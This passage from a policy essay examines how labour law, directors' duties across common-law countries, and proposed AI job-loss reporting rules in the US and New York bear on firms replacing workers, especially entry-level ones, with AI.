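The longer temporary contracts are likely to matter most for beginners, because German employers typically give such contracts to people starting their careers. A firm that can let a contract expire avoids the risk of an expensive dismissal, so it may be more willing to hire a beginner even if it does not know what AI will be able to do in two years.

But the beginner would have little security. With six extensions allowed within four years, the employer could decide about every seven months whether to keep the beginner. If software became good enough to do the job, the firm could replace the beginner without paying severance. Permanent staff would keep their protection, so the bill could widen the gap between them and new workers even if it created more entry-level jobs.

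Evidence from earlier European reforms of temporary work is somewhat reassuring. Manera and Uccioli found that manufacturers' innovation shifted towards new products after the reforms, which suggests that firms feel less need to save labour when hiring is less risky. But their study period ends in 2016, and office software can replace a clerk with much less investment than a new production line requires.

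### What directors owe employees

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines what the law requires of a board that is considering replacing employees with AI. "Agentic" AI can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The paper deals mainly with countries whose company law descends from Britain's, where directors have a duty to act in the company's best interests. Countries differ in how far that duty includes employees.

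| Approach | Countries | What the duty says about employees |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Australia, Ireland, South Africa | Nothing, although directors may consider them |
| Enlightened shareholder value | Britain | Directors must "have regard to" them while promoting the company's success for its shareholders |
| Stakeholder-friendly | Canada, New Zealand | Directors may consider interests beyond those of shareholders |
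| Stakeholder value | India | Directors must act in the interests of employees, shareholders and others, with no order of priority |

New Zealand added its wording only in 2023, and its government now proposes to remove it.

The differences are smaller in practice because employees can rarely enforce the duty. In most of these countries, employees cannot sue directors for breaching it, and judges are reluctant to second-guess commercial decisions. The paper concludes that a British board is probably safe from challenge if its minutes show that it considered employees even briefly. South Africa lets trade unions sue on the company's behalf, but such cases rarely succeed anywhere. Under employment law, replacing someone with AI does not in itself make the dismissal unfair if the company follows a fair redundancy process.

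The paper therefore recommends that boards do more than the law requires by discussing AI plans with employees early, retraining people where they can, and treating those who leave with respect. It argues that this also serves shareholders, because badly handled redundancies damage morale and the company's reputation. It cites an estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are suitable for retraining in AI, but the estimate does not measure how many displaced workers would find jobs in those occupations.

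One of its examples is Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reversed a plan to replace 45 call-centre workers with a chatbot that one of them had spent years helping to train. The bank admitted it had made mistakes, but it was under pressure from the employees' union as well as public opinion. The union had taken the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, so union power may explain the reversal as much as concern for reputation does.

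### The shareholder-primacy reply

Supporters of shareholder primacy respond that boards should not be responsible for protecting jobs. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 2001 that contracts and regulation should protect workers, while company law should make managers answer to shareholders. On this view, a government that thinks companies replace too many people should make dismissal more expensive or pay for retraining.

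The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in 2020 that directors have strong reasons to favour shareholders, so permitting them to consider employees' interests changes little when those interests conflict with shareholders'. They warned that this permission could also make managers less accountable and reduce the pressure for real regulation.

The evidence mostly supports their prediction. British law has required directors to consider employees' interests for more than 40 years, yet British firms more exposed to AI seem to have cut junior posts much as American firms did. In the United States, Falato and colleagues linked activist shareholders to large job losses, and a board that fears being replaced by such investors is unlikely to keep staff just because the law allows it. A voluntary commitment to employees probably works best at companies whose owners already agree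 with it.

But the reply depends on governments protecting workers by other means. American law does little for dismissed workers, so keeping boards out of the matter leaves American workers with few safeguards.

Entrants do badly under both views. British law refers to the interests of "the company's employees", which does not include applicants. The paper raises the question of whether boards should consider only their current staff, and notes that a longer view could greatly change decisions about AI, but it proposes no rule. Concern for reputation is also unlikely to help entrants. The 45 workers in Australia knew they were losing their jobs and had a union to complain for them, but people a company never hires usually don't know the job would have existed.

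### Reporting the jobs that AI replaces

No US federal law requires companies to report how many jobs AI has replaced, so Americans rely on announcements and surveys. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained largely because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for the same reason. The department would publish the results and could extend the rule to some private companies. The bill went to a Senate committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

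The bill would inform the public, but it would not make replacing workers more expensive or give employees a say. It would still improve on the monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which covers only announced cuts. Because the bill includes unfilled vacancies, it would capture job losses at a company that shrinks through attrition, as Procter & Gamble may do, and some of the harm to people entering the workforce. It would miss junior jobs that a growing company would once have created, because those jobs were never vacant.

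Employers could reasonably object that they often cannot tell which job losses AI caused. A company may cut 100 jobs because sales fell, then find that it can manage without them because of AI. Companies would classify such cases differently, making their figures hard to compare.

New York's experience suggests that some firms would also avoid the question. Employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state must normally give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has asked whether automation, including AI, was a cause. About a year later, no employer had reportedly said yes. Those that filed notices included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had both talked publicly about AI reducing their need for staff. Executives gain nothing by naming AI on a government form, though telling investors that AI is behind job cuts may please them.

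Governments could avoid this problem by asking companies for facts instead of reasons, such as how many people they employ and hire in each occupation and age group, and when they introduced a major AI system. Researchers could then compare companies with and without AI, as they have done with payroll records and résumés. They could add data on ownership, unions and works councils to test whether shareholder-led firms cut more entry-level jobs.
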